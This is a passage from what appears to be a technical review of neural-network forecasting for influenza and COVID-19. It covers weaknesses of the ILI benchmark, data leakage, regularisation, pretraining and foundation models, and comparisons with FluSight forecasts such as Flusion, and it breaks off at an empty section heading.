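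The test part is therefore about 193 weeks long, or less than four years. It yields 170 overlapping windows for 24-week forecasts and 134 for 60-week forecasts. But it has room for only eight separate 24-week periods or three separate 60-week periods, so a few unusual months can decide which model scores best.

A programming error makes the test even smaller in some studies. Software usually processes test windows in batches, and code that many research groups inherited from Informer, an early forecasting transformer, discards the last batch if it is incomplete. With 36-week forecasts and batches of 32, this would drop 30 of the 158 ILI test windows, all from the end of the series. A different batch size would drop a different number, so the score depends on a setting unrelated to forecasting. When Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the public code of several forecasting models in September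 2026, five repositories still had this default, even though other researchers had already documented the error. Their audit did not cover results on ILI.

The training and test periods also differ greatly. Researchers standardise each series with its mean and standard deviation in the training data, so a model that always forecast the training mean would have a mean squared error of about 1 if the test years resembled the training years. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) found that none of the models it compared had an error below 1, and advises caution with any result on this dataset.

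Even a reliable result would be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The benchmark's score averages the errors over every week of the forecast. The first four weeks make up 17% of a 24-week forecast and 7% of a 60-week one, and they usually have the smallest errors, so their share of the total error is even smaller. A model can score well by reproducing a typical season, but a forecast for next week depends mainly on the current level and growth of the epidemic.

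The 36-week input adds to the problem because it is shorter than the yearly cycle. A window that ends in early November starts in late February and may miss the previous winter's peak. Jafari and colleagues also object that a single national series hides differences between regions, and that studies using it ignore data revisions. The benchmark scores single-number forecasts rather than the quantiles that forecast hubs require.

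### Linear models against transformers

The benchmark became well known partly through *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, which Ailing Zeng and three colleagues published in 2022. They compared five transformers with models that calculate each future week as a weighted sum of the input weeks:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=b_h+\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} w_{hj}\,y_{t-j},$$

where $L$ is the input length and $h$ the number of weeks ahead. This is an autoregression with separate weights for each horizon. With 104 input weeks and 24 forecast weeks, it has 2,520 adjustable numbers, which all seven series share. A variant called NLinear subtracts the latest value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, so it can adjust when the level of the series changes. DLinear separates each window into a moving average and a remainder and gives each its own weights.

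The table gives the mean squared errors on ILI for these models, three of the transformers and the last-value forecast.

| Forecast length | Last value | Linear | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 6.59 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 2.22 | 3.23 | 3.48 | 5.76 |
| 36 weeks | 7.13 | 2.18 | 1.70 | 1.96 | 2.68 | 3.10 | 4.76 |
| 48 weeks | 6.58 | 2.26 | 1.72 | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 4.76 |
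| 60 weeks | 5.89 | 2.39 | 1.82 | 2.37 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 5.26 |

NLinear's error was 34% to 48% lower than that of the best transformer in the table. Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier papers had made transformers look good by comparing their direct forecasts with iterative forecasts from other models, whose errors compound. When they shuffled the inputs, the linear model's error on exchange-rate data rose by 27%, while the transformers' errors on the same data barely changed. This suggests that the transformers had learned little from the order of the inputs.

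The comparison on ILI was not entirely fair. The transformers received 36 weeks of data by default and DLinear received 104, so only DLinear's input covered two full yearly cycles. Zeng and colleagues defend unequal inputs by arguing that linear models underfit short windows and transformers overfit long ones.

The table also shows how much the scores depend on training. Ait Yahia and colleagues point out that DLinear can represent the same forecasts as the plain linear model, because adding two weighted sums of the same inputs gives another weighted sum of those inputs. Yet DLinear's error was 14% higher than the linear model's at 24 weeks and 10% lower at 36. These differences must come from how training set the weights, so a 10% gap between two other models on this benchmark is weak evidence that one has the better design.

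Nie and colleagues replied later in 2022 with PatchTST. To give the older transformers a fair comparison, they ran three of them with six input lengths and kept the best test result for each forecast length. This lowered FEDformer's 24-week error from 3.23 to 2.62, still worse than DLinear's. PatchTST's average error over the four forecast lengths was 1.54, 29% below DLinear's. But they left out NLinear, whose average in the earlier paper was 1.73, so PatchTST's error was only about 11% below that of the best linear model. They also left out ARIMA and LSTMs, because earlier papers had found them less accurate than transformers.

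PatchTST's score varied far more with input length. With only 24 weeks of input, its average error was 2.87, higher than for any of the three linear models.

Later papers have not settled the question, partly because they use inputs of different lengths. *Multi-resolution Time-Series Transformer for Long-term Forecasting* (2023) used 104 weeks and took most of the scores for competing models from Nie and colleagues, while *xPatch* (2024) compared models at 36 weeks. *Lightweight and Data-Efficient MultivariateTime Series Forecasting using Residual-Stacked Gaussian (RS-GLinear) Architecture* (2025) used 96 weeks for a new linear model. NLinear still did best overall in that comparison, but the transformers were older and their scores came from Zeng and colleagues.

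Copying scores also spreads mistakes. Zeng and colleagues list a mean squared error of 1.420 and a mean absolute error of 2.012 for Pyraformer, another transformer, at 24 weeks. A mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is 4.05 here, so at least one figure is wrong. Nie and colleagues repeated both figures in their table.

The linear models showed that the early transformers' complexity brought no benefit on this dataset, and PatchTST showed that a better-designed transformer could compete. But on the regional data of Jafari and colleagues, PatchTST was only 2% more accurate than an LSTM over one to four weeks. A large lead on the national benchmark is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the forecasts that health services use.

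### When a pretrained model has already seen the test data

Pretrained models add another source of data leakage, which the person running the test cannot prevent. Their developers train them on large collections of public time series. If a collection includes the national ILI series, the model has already trained on the test weeks, and splitting the series by date afterwards does not undo this.

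Training on related series can leak nearly as much information about the test period, because state ILI, hospital admissions and internet searches for flu symptoms all peak at about the same time as national ILI. Jafari and colleagues, for example, pretrained some networks on about three recent seasons of influenza admissions and then tested them on ILI. If any of those admissions came from the ILI test period, the networks had already learned from the same epidemics they were tested on.

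Language models used for forecasting may also have been trained on text that describes the epidemics in the test data. The best version of Hu and colleagues' model uses Qwen 2.5, which was released in 2024, and one of its tests uses Johns Hopkins COVID-19 data, which end in March 2023. Qwen's training text could easily include accounts of the COVID-19 waves in that data. The system converts the counts into lists of numbers instead of sentences, which probably makes it harder for the model to use such text but does not rule that out.

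One remedy is to test the models on series that none of them was trained on. *TS-ICL* (2026) does this with a collection called TIME, which it describes as free of leakage for every pretrained model it compares. Such a collection stays free of leakage only until a developer trains a new model on it. For influenza, the safest test uses data from weeks after the developers finished training the model.

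### A sounder protocol

A rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecaster's weekly work on past data. Suppose the first forecast date is Wednesday, November 1, 2023. The researcher retrieves the figures as CDC had published them that day, with the latest week ending on October 28. The researcher uses only those figures to scale the data, train the network and forecast the next four weeks. The researcher moves to November 8, adds the new week and any revisions, and repeats the process each week until the season ends. Finally, the researcher scores all the forecasts against one later version of the data, chosen in advance.

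Every modeling choice must rely only on information available at the time of the forecast. If 2023–24 is the test season, the researcher must use earlier seasons to choose the window length, the inputs and the size of the network. Other inputs, such as weather or genetic sequences, must enter the model with the same delays they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues followed several of these rules by freezing each series as it stood on the forecast date and delaying other inputs to match their publication.

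Retraining every week of a 30-week season with ten random seeds requires 300 training runs, so some researchers will retrain monthly instead to save computing time. They should test the same schedule they would use in practice. They should also report the average and spread over all seeds, or combine the runs into one forecast, because picking the best seed after the season also uses the test data to choose a model.

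Hu and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 4.92 ± 0.12 for their model on influenza admissions and 5.79 ± 0.19 for ContiFormer, each from five seeds. These ranges show that the lead does not depend on a lucky training run, but not whether it would hold in another winter.

Answering that requires data from more seasons, and few are available. Thirty weekly forecasts at four horizons for 53 places give 6,360 scores in a season, but they all come from one winter. If two models were equally good and equally likely to win any given season, a particular one would still win at least four seasons out of five 19% of the time. It would also have a one-in-sixteen chance of winning all four complete winters of compulsory NHSN reporting.

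Testing on archived data also cannot remove hindsight. A researcher who designs a network in 2026 already knows about Omicron and the early influenza peak of 2022, and may choose inputs or training seasons that suit those events. Registering forecasts before the outcome is known, as teams do when they submit to a forecast hub, prevents this and every leak described above. But it provides only one new test season a year, and teams often change their models between seasons. When dozens of teams take part, luck also explains part of the winner's lead in a single season.

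## Reducing overfitting with regularisation, pooled data and pretraining

Forecasters can reduce overfitting through regularisation, which restricts what the network learns and needs no new data, or by training the network on more data. The extra data usually has to come from other places, other diseases or computer simulations, and it helps only if those epidemics resemble the one forecasters want to predict.

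### Penalising large weights

Weight decay discourages a network from using large weights. It adds a penalty to the training loss, which is here the average squared error over $n$ examples:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The forecaster uses validation data to choose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easiest to see in a model with a single input, $\hat y=wx$. If $w_0$ is the best weight without a penalty and $S$ is the average of $x^2$, the best weight with the penalty is

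$$w=w_0\,\frac{S}{S+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, an input that varies every week and has $S=0.9$ keeps 90% of its weight. A signal that equals 1 in one week out of a hundred and 0 otherwise has $S=0.01$ and keeps only 9%. The penalty therefore shrinks weights most when they depend on a few unusual weeks. Many of those weights fit noise, but the weight on a real early sign of a new variant would shrink just as much.

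Small weights also pull the forecast towards a default, which depends on how the forecaster prepares the data. If a network predicts scaled counts directly, its default is a constant, which is a very poor forecast in January. The version of PatchTST that Jafari and colleagues used subtracts the window's last value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, so its default is to repeat that value. This is far more sensible for forecasts a few weeks ahead.

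### Dropout, early stopping and averaging

Dropout sets a random share $p$ of the numbers inside a network to zero at each training step and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$. The network uses all of them when it makes a real forecast. Because any number may be missing during training, the network cannot depend on one exact combination. If a linear model has dropout on its inputs, the average loss for one example is

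$$\Bigl(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Bigr)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2,$$

so dropout adds a weight penalty that grows with the size of the inputs.

Dropout on the inputs can do harm when they are raw counts. For the small autoregression with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, after weeks of 80 and then 100 admissions, the extra term with $p=0.2$ is $0.25\,(150^2+40^2)=6{,}025$. A model that averages the two weeks has an extra term of only 1,025. Dropout on the inputs therefore penalises subtracting one week from another, which is how the model measures growth. Dropout is safer inside the network, after the first layer has combined the weeks.

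Jafari and colleagues used dropout rates of 0.05 in their standard transformer, 0.1 in TFT and 0.2 in PatchTST. Their LSTM used no dropout but was nearly as accurate as PatchTST. Its short training of 100 steps probably helped.

Stopping training early works much like a weight penalty. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, each training step moves a pattern's weight a fixed fraction $a$ of the remaining distance to its final value, so after $t$ steps the weight has reached $1-(1-a)^t$ of that value. Patterns that vary more in the training data have a larger $a$. After 20 steps, a pattern with $a=0.1$ has 88% of its final weight and one with $a=0.001$ has 2%. A stopping point chosen using one validation winter may suit only that winter. A forecaster can instead average the best stopping point over several seasons, then train on all of them for that number of steps.

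Averaging the forecasts of several training runs reduces the part of the error that comes from random starting weights. Suppose two runs forecast 90 and 130 admissions, and 150 people are admitted. The squared errors are 3,600 and 400, with a mean of 2,000, but the average forecast of 110 has a squared error of 1,600. The gain equals the variance between the runs, so it can never be negative. If $M$ runs have errors with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

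$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging five runs reduces the variance by 40% and averaging ten reduces it by 45%. The reduction cannot exceed 50%, however many runs are used. Averaging cannot remove errors that the runs share because they were trained on the same few winters. Jafari and colleagues averaged the runs' errors instead of their forecasts, so a health agency that averaged the forecasts should get slightly lower errors than those reported.

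### One network for many places

Training one network on many locations is the simplest way to add data. It assumes that, after scaling, the same recent history leads to the same near future everywhere. The extra locations add few independent seasons but many more examples of how a given level and trend continue. Flusion pooled data across three surveillance series as well as many locations.

In *COUnty aggRegation mixup AuGmEntation (COURAGE) COVID-19 prediction*, Er, Yang and Zhao (2021) measured the benefit with a small transformer that predicts COVID-19 deaths over the next two weeks. They trained one version on data from 47 states and another on data from 3,206 counties, then added up the county forecasts for each state. Both versions received the past week's cases, deaths and mobility, plus the population. The table gives the average absolute error in state deaths for the second week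 ahead, in tests that ran until February 7, 2021.

| Training data end | Last value | State data | County data | County data with mixup | Average of the two county versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2020 | 102.2 | 123.1 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| December 1, 2020 | 106.7 | 147.5 | 98.2 | 84.4 | 86.4 |

The state version was less accurate than repeating the last value, and county data cut its error by about a third. The additional examples may not explain all of this gain, because county data also show where in a state deaths are rising, and summing the county forecasts partly cancels their errors.

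Pooling can hide real differences between places. The LSTM of Du and colleagues, for example, did worse in the Midwest in autumn 2020 because its forecasts followed the national trend. A forecaster can add an input that identifies the location, but the network then has to learn each location's peculiarities from that location's few seasons of data.

### Mixing series to create new ones

The mixup column in the table shows the effect of artificial examples. Mixup picks two training examples at random and blends both their inputs and their outcomes:

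$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is now a number between 0 and 1. Suppose deaths went from 80 to 100 to 120 in one county and from 200 to 150 to 110 in another. With $\lambda=0.7$, the new example goes from 116 to 115 to 117.

The method assumes that a blend of two histories leads to the same blend of their outcomes. This is fairly reasonable for counts, because the new series is what a region made of 70% of one county and 30% of the other would have reported. But blending a rise with a fall gives a nearly flat line, so the new examples contain fewer sharp changes than real epidemics.

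Er and colleagues found that mixup helped when deaths were changing quickly and hurt when they were fairly stable, the opposite of what one might expect. Between September 25 and October 28, 2020, when deaths were fairly stable, it raised the second-week error from 31.4 to 37.3. Between December 2 and January 17, when deaths changed quickly, it lowered the error from 98.2 to 84.4. This improvement comes from only one winter, but a likely reason for it is that mixup also acts as regularisation, making the network respond more smoothly to its inputs and so rely less on details of the first waves.

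COURAGE, the average of the versions with and without mixup, had errors of 32.2 and 86.4 in those two periods, close to the better version each time. From November 2020 to February 2021, its average error over both weeks was 69.0, against 68.2 for CDC's ensemble and 66.8 for the best individual model. The other teams submitted their forecasts live, whereas Er and colleagues made theirs afterwards, so COURAGE's third place probably overstates how well it would have done live.

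### Carrying past influenza seasons into the pandemic

In March 2020, ILI rose when it would normally have been falling, because COVID-19 has similar symptoms to those of influenza. Networks trained on past influenza seasons could not predict this, and COVID-19 data covered only a few weeks. *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2020) combined the two sources in a network called CALI-Net. One part is EpiDeep, trained on ILI since 2004, and the other is a GRU that receives 15 newer signals, including confirmed cases, tests, thermometer readings and health-related tweets. Shared layers turn the summaries from both parts into a forecast.

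The danger is that the old model passes on mistakes, which researchers call negative transfer. CALI-Net's training loss therefore rewards the new part for imitating the old one only where the old one was accurate. For example $i$, the imitation penalty is

$$\Phi_i\,(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}-\hat y_i^{\text{new}})^2,\qquad \Phi_i=1-\frac{(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}-y_i)^2}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the range of the old model's squared errors. If those errors run from 0 to 4, an example with a squared error of 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and the worst example gets a weight of 0. A second penalty pulls the internal summaries of the two parts together in the same way.

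The GRU is trained on ten regions and the nation together. A further penalty regularises the model by keeping the summaries of bordering regions similar, instead of pulling the weights towards zero.

CALI-Net clearly beat EpiDeep in all 11 areas during the unusual rise, from late February to mid-March. As ILI fell over the next four weeks, it was better in six of the 11. A GRU that used only the new signals kept predicting flat or rising national ILI, so the old seasons helped CALI-Net follow the decline. Over all seven weeks, CALI-Net and Delta Density, a statistical model with no COVID-19 data, were each the best model in five areas. The imitation penalties improved most one-week forecasts but seemed to make longer ones worse. Seven weeks of one spring cannot show whether the method would work in another pandemic.

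### Pretraining on other series

Pretraining goes further than pooling because the researcher can first train the network on series that measure a different disease or no disease at all. The researcher then continues training it on the target series, a step called fine-tuning. If the target data are few, the weights stay fairly close to their pretrained values. The assumption is that both sets of series share patterns such as trends that slow down, yearly cycles or the shape of a wave.

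Jafari and colleagues tested this on their regional ILI data, as part of a comparison of 17 neural models. Before fine-tuning, they pretrained two of the transformers on one of four sources: three seasons of influenza hospitalisations, weekly COVID-19 deaths, road traffic in California, or M4, a collection of about 100,000 time series from many fields. The table gives the mean squared error on later weeks from the same regions, averaged over the four horizons.

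| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Influenza hospitalisations | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic | 0.422 | 0.465 |

The best source reduced PatchTST's squared error by 6% and iTransformer's by 10%, so PatchTST's typical error fell by only about 3%. The gain was 4% for forecasts one week ahead and 6% for forecasts four weeks ahead.

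Jafari and colleagues attribute the success of pretraining on hospitalisations to their close link with ILI. But pretraining on road traffic, which carries no information about influenza, gave PatchTST nearly two thirds of the same gain. Most of PatchTST's gain must therefore come from something more general, such as starting weights that already respond sensibly to levels and trends. For iTransformer, hospitalisations had a clearer advantage over the other sources. Some of that advantage may come from leakage, because Jafari and colleagues give no cut-off date for the admissions data.

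PatchTST gained nearly as much from retraining on newer data of its own. Retraining after every 200 weeks of forecasts gave an error of 0.439, the same as without retraining. Retraining every 100 weeks lowered the error to 0.427, every 50 weeks to 0.424, and every 10 weeks to 0.422, the same as pretraining on road traffic. As with pretraining, nearly all the benefit came at the longer horizons.

### More history and a second signal

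The six-month test that compared three and twenty years of ILI history also tried two ways of using hospitalisations.

| Model | ILI history | Use of hospitalisations | Mean squared error, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 years | None | 0.583 |
| TFT | 3 years | Extra input | 0.486 |
| TFT | 20 years | None | 0.428 |
| TFT | 20 years | Pretraining | 0.346 |
| PatchTST | 20 years | None | 0.363 |
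| PatchTST | 20 years | Pretraining | 0.315 |

Adding seventeen more years of ILI data to the short history reduced TFT's error by 27%, compared with 17% from adding hospitalisations. Pretraining then cut TFT's error by another 19% and PatchTST's by 13%, two to three times PatchTST's 6% gain in the longer test. However, it did not improve PatchTST's one-week-ahead forecasts. The six-month test also contains at most one winter, and leakage would matter most in this test because the admissions data may include that winter.

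Adding ILI data also improved forecasts of hospitalisations, lowering the error of the full-sized LSTM by 18% and that of the very small LSTM by 10%. But the very small LSTM without ILI was still slightly more accurate than the full-sized one with it, so with three years of data, using a smaller network helped as much as adding a second surveillance series.

Jafari and colleagues' own network, MultiFoundationCore, had the lowest error in every comparison of average accuracy. It learns to combine the forecasts of several other models. In the main ILI test its error was 0.382, 7% below that of the best pretrained PatchTST. Averaging different models usually helps for the same reason that averaging seeds does, and different designs tend to make less similar mistakes than different seeds do. There was no plain average of the same forecasts for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the learned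 combination adds.

### Chronos, TimesFM and Chronos-2

Some pretrained models are meant to forecast a new series without fine-tuning (zero-shot forecasting). Amazon's Chronos does this by converting the series into tokens, like text. It divides each value by the average absolute value in the window and sorts the result into one of about 4,000 equal-width bins between −15 and 15. The bin number is the token. For example, weekly admissions of 120, 160 and 200 average 160, so they become 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and each bin is about 1.2 admissions wide.

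A transformer then estimates the probability of every bin for the next week, as a language model does for the next word. Chronos draws a bin at random from these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process for the following week. Many such runs give the quantiles. The method has two drawbacks for epidemics. First, the training loss is the same whether the forecast misses by one bin or by a thousand, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Second, the bins limit how high a forecast can go. If a state averaged 20 admissions a week over the input window, Chronos cannot forecast more than 300.

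Like PatchTST, Google's TimesFM turns patches of consecutive values into tokens instead of using bins, and it predicts the next patch as ordinary numbers. Its first version takes patches of 32 values and predicts 128 at a time, so a four-week forecast needs only one step and errors cannot compound. Chronos and TimesFM are far larger than most epidemic networks. *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists versions of Chronos with 8 million to 710 million weights, and versions of TimesFM with 200 million and 500 million.

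*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also uses patches and predicts all weeks at once, but can process several related series together. The model standardises each series and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large values (1 becomes 0.88, 10 becomes 3.0 and 100 becomes 5.3). This keeps extreme weeks within a manageable range without capping them. One kind of attention compares patches within a series, and another compares different series at the same point in time, so a forecast for Belgium can use data from France. The model outputs 21 quantiles, so a FluSight team would have to interpolate the other two it needs, at levels 0.025 and 0.975.

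Chronos-2 has 120 million weights. Its developers pretrained it on about 50 million series made by mixing real ones, along with 22 million synthetic series. In many of the synthetic series, one variable follows another after a delay, as hospital admissions follow infections.

### How well these models forecast influenza untuned

In tests by Jafari and colleagues, the best version of the original Chronos had an average error of 0.683, against 0.439 for PatchTST without pretraining. The two were close one week ahead, at 0.151 for Chronos and 0.129 for PatchTST, but four weeks ahead their errors were 1.247 and 0.722. The size of Chronos made almost no difference, with an average error of 0.719 for the largest version and 0.716 for a version with 20 million weights.

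Jafari and colleagues suspect that language-style tokens lose numerical detail. Their test cannot settle this, because the other networks had trained on many influenza seasons, while Chronos received only 52 weeks of data, covering at most one winter. The result for TimeLLM, which adapts the language model GPT-2 to time series, supports their view more strongly, because its average error was 0.724 even after training on ILI.

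Chronos-2 did much better in Europe. Ansari and colleagues compared it with the RespiCast ensemble on ILI and acute respiratory infections in 31 countries, using 67 weekly forecasts between October 2024 and January 2026. It was competitive one week ahead and had a significantly lower WIS at longer horizons, where the original Chronos had failed. It improved further when it forecast the countries jointly. Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, also report strong short-term accuracy for five pretrained models on influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), pretrained models generally outperformed the others.

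The European result is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but it covers only 67 weeks, which include fewer than two complete winters. The result would also overstate Chronos-2's advantage if the model received corrected counts instead of first reports.

### Regions left out of training

An untuned model also helps to interpret tests on new regions. Jafari and colleagues trained networks on some regions and tested them on others. The table compares the one-week errors in the new regions with those on later weeks from the training regions.

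| Model | Later weeks | Unseen regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, untuned | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| TFT | 0.143 | 0.191 | 34% |
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| iTransformer | 0.132 | 0.256 | 94% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that forecasting for unseen regions is harder, partly because ten regions offer little variety to learn from. Chronos's error also rose by 44% on the unseen regions, even though it had not trained on any of the regions, so much of the increase must come from the test data. PatchTST and TFT lost no more accuracy than Chronos, so what they had learned seems to carry over well to new regions. The LSTM and especially iTransformer depended more on the regions they had trained on.

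One caution is that the trained networks, unlike Chronos, may have learned from the same winters in neighbouring regions.

### Pretraining on simulated outbreaks

There are too few real epidemics to fill a large training set, but a mechanistic model can simulate as many as researchers want. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a network called Mantis on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data. Their simulator covers diseases that spread between people, through insects or through the environment, and it varies immunity, seasons and public-health measures. To imitate surveillance data, it then hides some cases, delays reports of others and adds noise. The transmission equations are used only to generate the training data, so Mantis's forecasts are not constrained to satisfy them.

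This approach assumes that the simulations include outbreaks like the real one, with similar reporting problems. The table gives errors relative to those of a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Target | Model | Relative absolute error | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | CDC ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | LSTM | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Local influenza admissions | Mantis | 0.85 | 0.86 |
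| | Seasonal ARIMA | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| | LSTM | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| ILI | Mantis | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| | Seasonal ARIMA | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| | LSTM | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Dudley and colleagues retrained the LSTM on the available history at every forecast date, but it still did worse than repeating the last value on all three targets. Mantis avoided this problem and roughly matched an ensemble of dozens of expert models on COVID-19 deaths. This result is the strongest evidence here that data from other sources can replace a long history.

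The influenza comparison did not include the FluSight ensemble, which is much harder to beat than an LSTM trained on a short series. The COVID-19 test was also limited because it was retrospective. No COVID-19 counts entered the training data, but Dudley and colleagues built the simulator after the pandemic and knew what kinds of waves and interventions it had involved. Live forecasts will provide a better test. Mantis was due to contribute to a local forecasting hub in Michigan in 2025–26, and health agencies in several countries now use it, according to *Reservoir* (2026), which presents the simulated data.

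*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) places more emphasis on the variety of the simulations. It argues that diseases differ in the stages an infected person passes through, so its network learns a set of building blocks from many transmission models and combines them for each new disease.

### When borrowed data mislead

A network can overfit to a simulator as easily as to data from a past winter, and testing it on new outbreaks from the same simulator may not reveal the problem. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) trained networks to give early warning of simulated outbreaks. The networks scored almost perfectly on new outbreaks from the same simulator, but all did poorly on one variable from a simulator with different dynamics.

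Pretraining on data from real epidemics can also make forecasts worse. Pretraining on COVID-19 deaths raised iTransformer's error on ILI by 4%, although it helped PatchTST. Lockdowns and new variants shaped the COVID-19 waves, many of which came at times of year when influenza is rare. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably correct for poor pretraining. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), which used data from business processes, fine-tuning usually improved pretrained models but sometimes made them worse.

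Pretraining on a very large dataset also does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues (2025) tested TimeGPT, a transformer pretrained on over 100 billion data points, on monthly dengue cases in 14 provinces of Peru. Its WIS on a logarithmic scale was 0.41 with climate data and 0.42 without. Repeating the last value did better, at 0.38, as did a seasonal ARIMA model, at 0.36. The version of TimeGPT with climate data was the best of all the models at recognising the first month of an outbreak, but this result seems to be based on only about eleven outbreaks.

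## How accurate neural models are beside tree-based, statistical and mechanistic ones

Forecast hubs give the fairest comparison between kinds of model, because live forecasts rule out leakage. Hubs have included neural networks for years, but other kinds of model have led most of the recent rankings. Neural networks often do better in retrospective tests, partly because these tests leave out some of the difficulties of live forecasting.

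### Ten seasons of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared the models from six seasons of ILI forecasts (2014–15 to 2019–20) and four seasons of hospital-admission forecasts (2021–22 to 2024–25). Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the ILI seasons, but there was no consistent difference between the types in the admission seasons.

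Machine-learning models may have caught up, but the target, the scoring rule and the competing teams also changed, and four seasons are too few to show that the model types are now equally accurate.

Results for machine learning as a whole also reveal little about neural networks. For its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC sorted models by the words in their teams' descriptions. It classed a model as artificial intelligence and machine learning if the description included "LSTM", "neural" or "deep", but also if it included "random forest", "lightGBM" (a gradient-boosting program) or "Bayesian", which describes a way of estimating almost any kind of model. A model could belong to several categories.

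A team's experience may matter as much as its type of model. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may explain this, but teams with poor results may also be more likely to drop out.

Many individual models fail to beat the last-value baseline. Mathis and colleagues report that only 6 of 23 beat it in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 in 2022–23, and CDC counted 19 of 28 in 2023–24. The ensemble is far more reliable and ranked near the top in all ten seasons. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) found that the ensemble's average WIS on state and territory forecasts was 27% lower than the baseline's in 2022–23, 25% lower in 2023–24 and 40% lower in 2024–25.

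They also tried giving more weight to teams that had scored well in the previous two, four or six weeks. The best weighting scheme for states improved on the ordinary ensemble by 4% to 13%, but no single scheme was best in all three seasons. In 2022–23, one weighted average of the national forecasts had a WIS 3.5 times that of the ordinary ensemble. The best models changed during each season, so good scores over a few weeks are not a good reason to trust one model over the others.

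### How Flusion won in 2023–24

Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was the only model that beat the ensemble in 2023–24. It averages the quantiles from two sets of gradient-boosted trees and an autoregression, and contains no neural network.

Ray and colleagues had only one normal season of NHSN admissions, so they also trained the trees on two longer series, FluSurv-NET admission rates and ILI+. To make the three series comparable, they converted NHSN counts to rates per 100,000 people and took the fourth root of every value, which turns a sixteenfold rise into a doubling. They then divided each location's series by its 95th percentile and subtracted its mean.

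Each training example describes one place in one week with 114 inputs, 65 of which only identify the location. Others give the week of the season, the time before or after Christmas, the population and the latest value. Several measure the recent level, how fast it is changing, and whether that change is speeding up or slowing down. The trees are given growth rates as inputs, whereas an LSTM has to learn to calculate them from the counts.

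The trees predict how much the scaled series will change between the latest report and the target week. The forecast adds this change to the latest value, so it can exceed any past count. Trees that predicted the count itself could hardly do this, because their predictions come from outcomes in the training data.

For each of the 23 quantile levels, Ray and colleagues fitted 100 boosted models and took the median of their predictions. They fitted each model to a random 70% of the seasons, so no single winter could influence all 100. The autoregression is much smaller, with 24 coefficients that all locations share. It uses the past eight weeks of admissions and a marker for Christmas.

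Flusion's relative WIS for the season was 0.610, compared with 0.731 for both the ensemble and the next-best team. Its intervals were slightly too wide, with 58% of outcomes inside the 50% intervals. Several northern states had a second peak in late February or early March, but Flusion and the ensemble both typically predicted that admissions would keep falling.

After the season, Ray and colleagues reran Flusion and several reduced versions of it on the data that had been available each week. The full model scored 0.622 in this test, slightly worse than its live score, because its design had changed during the season.

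| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flusion | Three series for the trees, all locations | 0.622 | 56% |
| Main trees alone | Three series, all locations | 0.625 | 53% |
| Main trees, one location at a time | Three series, one location | 0.780 | 33% |
| Autoregression alone | NHSN only, all locations | 0.815 | 49% |
| Main trees without the older series | NHSN only, all locations | 0.857 | 36% |
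| Last value | None beyond past changes | 1.000 | 28% |

The main tree-based model did about as well alone as in the three-model combination, but it benefited greatly from pooled data. Training it without the two older series raised its WIS by 37%, and training it separately for each location raised it by 25%. Both reduced versions also produced intervals that were far too narrow, as one would expect from overfitted models.

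With only the short NHSN record, the autoregression beat the trees, so boosting needed the extra examples to do well. Ray and colleagues did not train a neural network on the same data and inputs, so their results are much stronger evidence that pooling data helps than that trees outperform networks. Neural networks also gained from related series in the tests by Jafari and colleagues, though by less.

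How the series were prepared mattered less. Omitting the fourth-root transform raised the relative WIS of the main trees to 0.642. Omitting the corrections for changes in testing and reporting lowered it to 0.600, so those corrections slightly worsened the forecasts. All these figures come from one season.

### A neural network in three live seasons

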